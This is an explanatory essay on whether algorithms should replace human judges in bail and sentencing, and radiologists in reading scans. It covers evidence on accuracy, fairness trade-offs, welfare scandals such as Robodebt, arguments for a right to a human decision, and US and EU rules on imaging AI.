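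The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor and too harsh with low-risk people whose current charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from every level of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. A program trained only to imitate the judges also did better than they did, presumably because it applied their usual standards without the day-to-day variation. That is hard to explain if the judges departed from those standards mostly because they knew something useful that the program didn't.

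Stevenson and Doleac doubt that all of these were errors. They think judges are reluctant to jail teenagers and young adults even at bail hearings, where the law tells them to consider only risk. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a judge who deliberately spares them looks like one who can't recognise danger. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, still found that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Letting the algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occurred was a clear improvement, but whether it should make every decision depended on how one weighs jailing against misconduct.

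The study therefore supports premise 1 for a purpose-built program in one city. It says less about the simpler tools that courts actually use.

### Algorithms against lay people

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reported that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants correctly predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and earlier convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 features.

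More complicated algorithms did not improve on that formula. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid concluded that the problem may be that "there's no signal", rather than that the algorithms are too simple. Sharad Goel of Stanford replied that judges have much more information than the volunteers did, and that the extra information can make their predictions worse by introducing biases.

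Lin, Jung, Goel and colleagues (2020) then tested the point in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* by repeating the experiment with 645 participants. Under the original conditions, they found almost the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. But those conditions made the task unusually easy. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. Nearly half of the defendants had also reoffended, so participants who predicted reoffending about half the time were close to the actual rate.

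When the task was to predict violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, the results changed:

| Predicting violent rearrest | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without feedback | 60% |
| People with feedback | 83% |
| COMPAS | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody will be rearrested | 89% |

Participants still overestimated the risk of rearrest, even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them how rare it was. The last row shows that COMPAS's 89% is not impressive either. In a group where few people reoffend, a better test is whether a forecaster can rank people by risk.

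Lin and colleagues also compared people with the LSI-R, another common tool, using records that added details such as work and substance use. In one state, the half of the defendants whom people rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The half that the LSI-R rated riskiest included 74%. In another state, the LSI-R led by only 62% to 57%. The added details improved the researchers' own statistical model but hardly helped the human participants.

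Lin's reply shows that Dressel and Farid's result doesn't generalise, and that people are poor at using many facts at once. But neither experiment tested judges, who have training and meet the defendant, though they also have to deal with irrelevant details that Lin's team left out. The volunteers' predictions are a reasonable measure of untrained intuition, which is a lower standard than premise 1 requires.

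### Why fairness measures conflict

An algorithm can be equally accurate for two groups but make one kind of mistake more often for one of them. In *Machine Bias*, the journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and accused the algorithm of bias against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had put 45% of black defendants in a higher-risk category, but only 23% of white defendants.

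Northpointe answered that the score was equally informative about black and white defendants. The journalists' own analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), supports this. When COMPAS predicted that someone would reoffend, it was right for 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white ones.

Both sides' figures were correct, but they measured different things. Northpointe used the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. The journalists used the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. The two measures are linked through the true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, and the base rate *p*, the share of the group who reoffend.

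In a group of N people, *p* × N reoffend, and the score flags TPR × *p* × N of them. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − *p*) × N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

Two groups with the same PPV and TPR must therefore have different false positive rates if their base rates differ. In this example, both PPV and TPR are 0.6:

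| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, a flagged person has a 60% chance of reoffending. But people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. A court could reduce this gap by raising the score required to flag someone in group A. It would then miss more of the people in group A who do reoffend, and would treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

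Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, called the gaps in Broward County a direct consequence of using an unbiased instrument on groups with different rates of reoffending. In the 2017 version, Chouldechova proves that several common fairness criteria can't all hold when those rates differ. The journalists' figures imply reoffending rates of about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If COMPAS had had a positive predictive value of 61% and a true positive rate of 62% in both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The difference in reoffending rates alone would therefore produce roughly three quarters of the gap in false positive rates.

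According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how the journalists assembled their data inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the positive predictive values, but has little effect on the false positive rates at the centre of the dispute.

The arithmetic can't determine which measure matters. A judge deciding what to do with a flagged defendant needs to know how often flags are right. ProPublica, which published the investigation, replied to Northpointe that defendants see things very differently, especially those the score wrongly classes as future criminals. The base rates are also rates of rearrest, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from the police. A score with equal measured PPVs may then be overestimating the risk from black defendants.

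A judge would face the same conflict, since the formula applies to anyone who sorts people into two categories. It also applies to mammograms if one group of women has a higher rate of cancer than another. But a false alarm on a mammogram usually leads to another test, while a defendant who is wrongly flagged may be jailed.

### What judges do with the scores

Virginia began giving judges risk scores for certain felony cases in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cutoff for recommended leniency with people just above it. The two groups are nearly identical apart from the recommendation, so the recommendation must explain any jump in sentences at the cutoff. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

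The judges used the scores, giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change as a result. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, the judges seemed to use the scores less, unlike the radiologists who rejected fewer and fewer of the blood clots that software flagged.

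Age is part of the explanation, because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After the scores were introduced, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. The published version of the study (2024) concludes that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. A judge who overrides the score for a 19-year-old may know that the risk is high, so counting the override as a mistake assumes that the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime.

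Bail is a fairer test of premise 2, because judges are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. Cases went to judges more or less at random. For each judge, the paper estimates how many released defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as the judge did. Holding that share fixed keeps a judge from looking less skilled merely for being more lenient than the algorithm.

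On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. Most of the judges overturned too many correct recommendations for each wrong one they corrected.

The other 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar defendants as far as the records show, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while their colleagues said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Their colleagues also overreacted to out-of-state addresses, which predict little,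 and jailed more low-risk people after a defendant in another of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime.

A court could identify its better judges by measuring each judge's overrides, as Angelova and colleagues did. It could not easily have picked them from their CVs, because their politics and experience were similar to other judges', though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The study covered only 62 judges, so the better 10% is about six people, and the description of what good judges do is tentative.

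### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The only randomised trial so far provides evidence against premise 1. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings. Imai and colleagues published an early analysis in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

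Random assignment gets around the problem of selective labels. Suppose that in every 100 cases without the scores, the judge releases 75 people on a signature, of whom 15 offend and 60 don't. In every 100 cases with the scores, the judge also releases 75, of whom 13 offend and 62 don't. Because cases are assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. With the scores, the judge must therefore have set cash bail for two more of those people and for two fewer people who would not have offended. That is four fewer errors per 100 cases, and calculating it doesn't require knowing what any particular person on cash bail would have done.

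In the real data, the scores did not significantly affect the judge's errors. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75% after seeing it, so the scores changed few decisions.

The PSA would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge ordered it in about 25%, and it was harsher mainly toward people who would not have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for its error rates because it decided no cases by itself, but it clearly had more false positives than the judge. A large language model available by 2024 also did worse than the judge, though newer models might do better.

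Whether the judge did better overall than the PSA depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new violent crime, the judge did better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offender. Many people would consider a violent crime more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary bail, and in that range the data don't clearly favour either. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and none clearly favoured the PSA.

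The results on bail overrides don't necessarily contradict this, because they come from a different comparison. Angelova and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges at the same release rate. In Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, so some of its false positives may come from where officials set the cutoff rather than from how well it ranks defendants. A more lenient formula might have done better. The Wisconsin trial is strong evidence against letting that county's recommendations take effect automatically, but weaker evidence that judges recognise risk better than algorithms.

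Recommendations can also change who gets the blame for a bad decision, which gives judges a reason to follow them without checking whether they are right. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, apart from any effect of the prediction itself. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice is less likely to be blamed if that person commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal, with little change in misconduct.

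### How the claim compares with imaging

Premise 1 requires only that the algorithm make fewer errors than people do, so even a mediocre algorithm can satisfy it. With an AUC of 0.70, a risk score ranks a person who will reoffend below one who won't about 30% of the time. For AI in mammography, the corresponding figure is about 11%. But judges face the same difficult forecast and are also inconsistent. For bail, a well-designed algorithm probably ranks defendants better than most judges, and Angelova's results are evidence that many existing overrides make decisions worse. Those results come from real decisions, whereas much of the evidence against human review in radiology comes from experiments in which no patient was at risk.

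An algorithm's advantage over judges is harder to establish than one over radiologists in breast screening, where researchers can follow up women whom both the program and the radiologists cleared. To learn what jailed defendants would have done, a court would have to release some of them at random, including those whom no judge would now release. Few voters would accept that, so estimates for the most dangerous defendants will continue to rest on assumptions.

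An algorithm may be better than a judge at predicting who will reoffend, but that prediction is only part of a sentencing decision. The court must still decide how long a 19-year-old should spend in prison. Even for bail, no algorithm has yet decided cases alone in an experiment, so the claim that courts would make fewer errors without judges is still a forecast based on past records.

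## Why accuracy may not be enough when rights are at stake

Suppose a machine predicts reoffending better than any judge, but its only outputs are "detain" and "release", and nobody can explain how it produces them. A court begins jailing people based only on these outputs. One of them would have committed no crime if the court had released him.

Even if a machine is at least as accurate as a judge, a man jailed because of its decision could complain that he doesn't know why he is in jail, that the decision was based on how other people had behaved, and that he can find nobody who is responsible for it.

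Now suppose that an equally opaque program misses a woman's cancer on a mammogram. She might also want to know why, but her main complaint would be the missed cancer, because she mostly wanted a correct answer from the scan. The program gave her a better chance of one than any radiologist could.

Premise 4 of the argument from accuracy, that error rates and cost are all that matter, is more plausible for the woman than for the man. She benefits from the program's accuracy herself, she could have asked for a second opinion, and her cancer will eventually prove the program wrong. The court jails the man to protect other people, he can't refuse to go, and nothing can prove that he would have stayed out of trouble. There are five main arguments that he should get a human decision, and some of them also apply to her.

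### Reasons that a person can dispute

Before the state jails someone, it should give that person a fair chance to dispute the grounds. Nobody can dispute grounds they don't know, and this machine doesn't provide any. So a court shouldn't jail people based on the machine's output, however accurate it is.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Taylor might have spotted it sooner if she had seen what the check had found. Her case supports telling people the grounds for a decision, which is possible even when a human doesn't make the decision.

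It is also unclear how much judges' reasons reveal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal concerned a senior military commander convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In some versions the commander regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he ridiculed the tribunal. The versions also differed in whether precedent favoured upholding or overturning the conviction.

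The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic commander, though sympathy was supposed to be legally irrelevant. The precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. None of their written explanations mentioned sympathy.

GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. When the precedent favoured upholding the sympathetic commander's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. Posner and Saran then told it to apply five judicial philosophies in turn, and it upheld the conviction every time. When told to decide like a judge who cares about practical consequences, it gave more practical reasons for the same result. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of AI rulings that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations".

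Stated reasons are useful even when they aren't the real motive. If a ruling relies on two missed court dates, the defendant can show that he was in hospital on one of them. A higher court can check whether the reasons support the result, and lawyers can quote them in the next case. They can all do the same with reasons written by a language model. A court could also rerun the model without the disputed fact to see whether the result changes, which it can't do with a judge. This argument therefore rules out the silent machine in the thought experiment, but not a machine that gives reasons.

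### Treatment as an individual

A risk score describes a group. If it gives a defendant a 60% chance of reoffending, about 60 of every 100 people with the same recorded facts are expected to reoffend, and the defendant may be one of the other 40. Some argue that the state should jail people only because of what they themselves have done or are likely to do, and that a statistic about other people can't establish this.

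Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on facts that can be counted. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, counts a defendant's missed court dates but does not account for why the defendant missed them.

But judges generalise too. A judge who trusts a defendant with a steady job relies on a belief about people with steady jobs, probably based on fewer cases than the algorithm's designers used. Many of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. If treating people as individuals means considering more facts about them, a machine that weighs hundreds of facts may do it better than a judge.

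A judge can consider a fact that no designer thought of, such as a letter from the hospital, but a language model can read the letter too. The need to consider such facts therefore supports a right to add information to one's file more than a right to a human decision.

A more radical version of the argument is that people are free to defy predictions, so the state should never jail anyone for a crime they haven't committed yet. That may be right, but it applies equally to a judge who jails people on a hunch, so it is a reason to jail fewer people before trial, whether a judge or an algorithm decides.

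Patients have less reason to object to decisions based on group statistics. If 24% of women with similar scans have cancer, a doctor who recommends a biopsy for that reason is treating the patient well. But a patient may have facts to add, such as a lump she has felt that isn't in the program's data.

### Someone to hold responsible

Anyone who uses the state's power to take away a person's liberty or income should have to explain the decision and accept the blame if it was wrong. A program can't do this. But that doesn't mean a person must make each decision, because the officials who chose the program could answer for all of them. Two welfare scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, show how this can fail in practice.

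Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed the human check. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match, a computer often divided the yearly income evenly, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a man earned $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, or $19,500 in total, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. His income averaged $750 over the year's 26 fortnights. The computer would treat him as having earned $750 in each fortnight he was on benefits and reported no income, and the government would demand that he repay benefits he had been entitled to.

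Before Robodebt, staff looked into these mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

An official who looked at the man's payslips would have seen at once that he owed nothing, so a human check would have stopped many of these demands. But the averaging was inaccurate as well as unfair, so people who care only about error rates should have opposed it too, and Robodebt is therefore not a counterexample to premise 4. The scheme is better evidence about appeals. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against the averaging in individual cases. The government didn't challenge those rulings in court, but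 it kept using the method for more than two years.

Human review did not stop the Dutch tax authority from wrongly treating tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013, a program scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the program counted lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials received no information about why it had flagged a file. The authority often demanded all of a family's benefit back over a small fault, such as a missing signature. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

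More human review alone would not have protected these parents. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019, so even parents who got a hearing before a judge could lose everything. To help, an official would have needed to know why the program had flagged the family and had the power to demand less than the full amount.

Ministers in both countries were responsible for the schemes throughout. But the people who could see the errors lacked the power to stop them, and those with the power didn't look or didn't act. The best way to meet the demand for responsibility is therefore to have a named official who must monitor the program's errors and can switch it off. A judge's signature on each decision may add little, especially if following a recommendation protects the judge from blame, as Albright's bail study suggests.

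This argument applies fully to medicine. If a program misses a woman's cancer, she needs to know whether the hospital or the manufacturer will be held responsible.

### Judgment by someone who could stand in the same place

All three arguments so far may weaken as machines improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) presents a defence of human judgment meant to hold even if machines became better at every measurable part of the job. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment in return. A juror may one day be a defendant, and knowing this affects how the juror judges. A machine cannot stand trial, so they conclude that it should not judge people who can, and that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

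In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One purpose might be to stop powerful people from imposing burdens they will never bear. A machine has no privileges to protect, and the legislators who write the rules it applies would still have to live under them. Role reversal among humans is also often theoretical, since a well-paid judge is unlikely ever to need welfare or struggle to afford bail.

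A defender could say that equality is about status, not probabilities. Taking away someone's vote would be an insult even though one vote almost never decides an election. This is a good answer, and if it is right, every case needs a human.

But if the New York bail study is even half right about how far an algorithm could reduce jailing without more crime, a right to a human decision would keep many people in jail who would otherwise be released. Most of them would probably prefer the algorithm and a better chance of going home. American defendants can often give up their right to a jury, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't be able to give up this right too.

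Role reversal doesn't obviously apply to mammograms. Radiologists can get cancer, but that isn't what entitles them to read scans, and they don't exercise power over a patient the way a judge does over a defendant.

### Mercy when a rule misfires

Any rule will eventually be cruel or pointless to apply in some case. A judge can then make an exception, which is what the Dutch parents needed someone to do. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy is central to a humane legal system and that automating it is impossible, even in principle. This may be because a program that reduced sentences under certain conditions would only be applying another rule, which would eventually fail in the same way.

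A second experiment with AI and federal judges tests how readily each departs from the law. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used the case of a woman who was badly injured in a friend's car and suffered $750,000 in pain and similar losses. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state with the closest ties to the dispute, which the experiment's original designers took to be the state where both friends lived.

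GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro was just as consistent, but the 61 judges gave it only 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. They avoided it more often under South Dakota's loose test than under Wyoming's strict rule, which suggests that some thought the cap unjust and used the discretion they had. In 2019, soon after the judges took part, the Kansas Supreme Court ruled that the cap, which some of them had avoided, was unconstitutional. GPT-5, which received the same case papers in 2025, applied the cap whenever those papers required it.

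This supports human discretion, but only to a limited extent. Judging by the percentages, about 29 judges departed from the designers' answer, and about 10 of them did so by imposing the cap where the law did not call for it, which was not merciful to the injured woman. Some of these judges may have read South Dakota's test differently, which Posner and Saran consider reasonable, and others may have mixed up where the friends lived. The results in the war crimes case are also hard to see as mercy, because the judges upheld the sympathetic commander's conviction more often when precedent favoured overturning it than when precedent favoured upholding it.

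The experiments also show that some models can bend a rule, since GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 4 avoided the cap much as the judges did. The newest models were the strictest, perhaps because developers train them to follow rules or because they learn from judges' official explanations. GPT-4o decided the war crimes case as law students did, but that doesn't prove it is a worse judge than the professionals, though Posner and Saran argue that it must be. Students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring something irrelevant.

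Mercy matters only to people who face a harsh outcome, and no defendant needs a human to approve his release. So even if machines can't be merciful, a court could let a machine release defendants and have a judge consider everyone it would detain.

### A right to a better machine

Discretion also makes outcomes depend on who is judging. Suppose three judges would sentence the same man to 12, 24 and 60 months. Their average is 32 months, and their sentences differ from it by about 19 months on average. A program that always gave him 30 months would be much closer to the average than any of the judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) similarly reports that every language model tested deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did.

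The researchers suggest that the models' sentences may be more accurate. That is doubtful, because a program that matches the judges' average will be too harsh if judges are generally too harsh. But the man has a real grievance if he gets 60 months because he happened to draw the third judge. Even the order of the evidence can affect how judges assess a criminal case, according to research summarised in a paper co-written by the psychologist Andy Wills.

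Huq takes such failings seriously. He considers whether people need a right to a human decision to ensure accuracy, to let them take part and hear reasons, to guarantee individual treatment, or to prevent wider social harm, and concludes that none of these provides a general justification. He also thinks human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to, since people design and train the machines. Such a right therefore determines only when a person gets involved.

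Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where a computer program had been very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions in 2018 and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision, which European data protection law already recognises in a limited form. In statistics, a reoffending risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it rates at 30% go on to reoffend. This is a low standard on its own, because a program could meet it by giving every defendant the average risk. Huq's standard is more demanding and also covers due process, privacy and discrimination.

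His proposal applies to decisions that officials make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as welfare, bail and the predictions used in sentencing. It leaves out many questions that courts now settle at trial.

Huq is also wary of individual appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. Suppose that a program gives 100 of 1,000 students the wrong grade. If appeals correct 20 of these grades but also raise 40 low grades that were right, 120 grades are now wrong. Huq therefore wants reviewers to examine both individual complaints and the performance of the whole system.

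Robodebt supports Huq on this, because rulings in individual cases did not stop the scheme. But it also reveals a weakness in his proposal, which is that a person who gets one wrong decision can't tell whether the program is badly calibrated. That takes data on thousands of cases, which the government usually holds. The right Huq proposes would do little for the man in jail unless the court had to publish those data or let outsiders test the program. It would also give him nothing if the program were well calibrated and he was one of its unavoidable errors, though he would still want to know why he was in jail.

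### Do people see machine decisions as unfair?

People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court that most people distrusted could do harm even if its decisions were accurate. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found in two experiments that people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret.

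The gap also came more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether it would let people speak or would understand their point of view. As Chen and colleagues note, the public may not think human judges have a fairness advantage that machines could never match. If so, an AI with a good record could win people over.

Opinions also depend on whether researchers ask before or after a decision. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, over 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to make the decision. Yet participants rated human decisions more favourably afterwards. They judged decisions mainly by how much money they received and by their own ideas of fairness.

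These findings are useful to a government that wants people to accept a new system, but they can't show what the man in jail deserves. People could accept a procedure that treats him badly, particularly if they don't expect to face it themselves.

### When proof of accuracy is enough

The best case for accepting unexplained decisions comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. To justify a recommendation fully, a doctor would need a correct account of what causes what in the body, which medicine often lacks. When that knowledge is uncertain, a plausible explanation can be false, and careful proof that a treatment or test works is more valuable than the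 explanation.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote describes a consistency argument that medical AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. By this argument, if a trial is sufficient evidence for a drug, it should also be sufficient for an AI system.

Unlike a pill, whose chemistry stays the same, a program can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner. An explanation may not reveal this kind of failure, but tests on X-rays from Indiana exposed the shortcut in the copy of CheXNet, and monitoring of recalls exposed the unsuitable thresholds in Google's mammography program.

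Explanations may still help a doctor who makes the final decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even a rough account of a program's reasoning can make doctors who use the program more accurate and help them justify what they do. These benefits don't apply when a program works without a doctor. Blackman's 2025 review finds a compelling case against unexplainable programs that act autonomously, but not against all unexplainable medical AI. But London's reasoning seems to apply to autonomous programs too. If such a program has done at least as well as doctors in good trials and is monitored afterwards, patients would gain little from rejecting it just because nobody can explain it.

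London's argument is much weaker for bail. It depends on being able to prove that the program is accurate, and courts can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. It also assumes that the person affected wants what the program is meant to achieve. That is true of a patient being checked for cancer, but not of a defendant who may be jailed to lower the crime rate.

Some medical decisions are more like bail decisions in this respect. If a hospital uses a program to decide which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, the patient who doesn't get it has the same reasons as the defendant to ask for an explanation and for someone to be accountable for it.

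### Which arguments require a human in every case

| Argument | What it requires | Does it apply to reading scans? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to dispute | Checkable reasons and a chance to answer them | Only slightly |
| Individual treatment | A way to add facts the program lacks | Yes, for symptoms and history |
| Responsibility | Someone who answers for the program and can stop it | Yes |
| Role reversal | A human judge in every case, unless the defendant declines | No |
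| Mercy | A human who can make an exception to a harsh result | Hardly at all |

Of the five arguments, only role reversal requires a human in every case. People are also most likely to reject it, because it applies no matter how many errors the human adds. The other four require less, and for many decisions a right of appeal to a person would be enough. For example, someone whose benefits were cut by a program could give their reasons to an official with the power to restore the benefits, as long as payments continue in the meantime.

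An appeal after a defendant has been jailed comes too late, because the defendant can lose a job or a home within days and no later ruling can restore the time spent in jail. A judge should therefore hear the defendant before detention takes effect and have the authority to depart from the risk score. This requires a human decision whenever the score would lead to detention, but not when it would lead to release.

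An appeal would do little for the woman whose cancer was missed, because she believes her scan was clear. A more accurate reading would help her, whether or not a radiologist takes part in it.

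## What the law requires of human review

In the United States, a physician must interpret every mammogram, however accurate the software is. European law has no such rule for scans in general, but it restricts fully automated decisions about loans, benefits and jail. Most of these rules specify whether a person must take part, but few require evidence that the person improves the result.

### American rules for imaging

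Federal regulation *§ 900.12 Quality standards* (eCFR) generally requires a physician to have a state medical licence, 60 hours of education in mammography and 240 supervised readings before interpreting mammograms independently. After that, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every two years. Each report must name the physician who interpreted the mammogram. Mitchell Katz wanted hospitals to press New York State to change its rules, but the state can't waive these federal requirements.

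The rule keeps a person involved but does not guarantee a careful reading. It sets no minimum time, so a radiologist could comply while spending 16 seconds on an examination that software has tagged as normal, a typical time in PRAIM. The experience requirement protects against loss of practice. If software cleared 57% of mammograms, a radiologist who now reads 1,500 in two years would read about 645 and would no longer qualify.

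For other scans, the main federal hurdle is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most imaging software reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance covers a stated use, so clearing a program to assist radiologists does not establish that it can work without them. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), under guidance from January 2026 the FDA still oversees all software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis. That generally includes online services that interpret scans for consumers.

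In April 2026 the FDA refused a request from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from this review. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists readily notice changes in a program that could make it unsafe. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA replied that nobody may know the right answer until a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a physician often can't tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA was right not to accept human review as a substitute for testing the software, because reviewers in experiments often followed wrong advice.

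The FDA has authorised IDx-DR to work alone on retinal photographs, but it hasn't authorised any program to work alone on mammograms. In June 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to a program from Aidoc that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). This status speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit Aidoc to sell the program.

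FDA authorisation would not settle whether a program is practising medicine, which the states regulate. The New York State Education Department (2026), which oversees medical licensing, has published plans for a working group to look for gaps in the rules on autonomous AI that does a physician's work.

In January 2026, Utah began waiving its rules to let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board had learned of the programme only after it launched, according to an opinion article in STAT News (2026). A state could similarly waive its rules to let AI read chest X-rays, but a hospital would still need suitable software and a way to get paid, since Medicare and Medicaid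 require a physician's final read.

### What a European certificate settles

To sell a medical device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark. Most imaging AI must first pass an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated for this work. The notified body examines the evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended, the maker's quality system, and its plans for monitoring. Vara's software was certified through this process to clear mammograms on its own.

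The certificate lets Vara sell the program across the EU for that purpose, but national guidelines determine whether a screening programme can use it. A country whose guidelines require two radiologists to read every mammogram would have to change them first.

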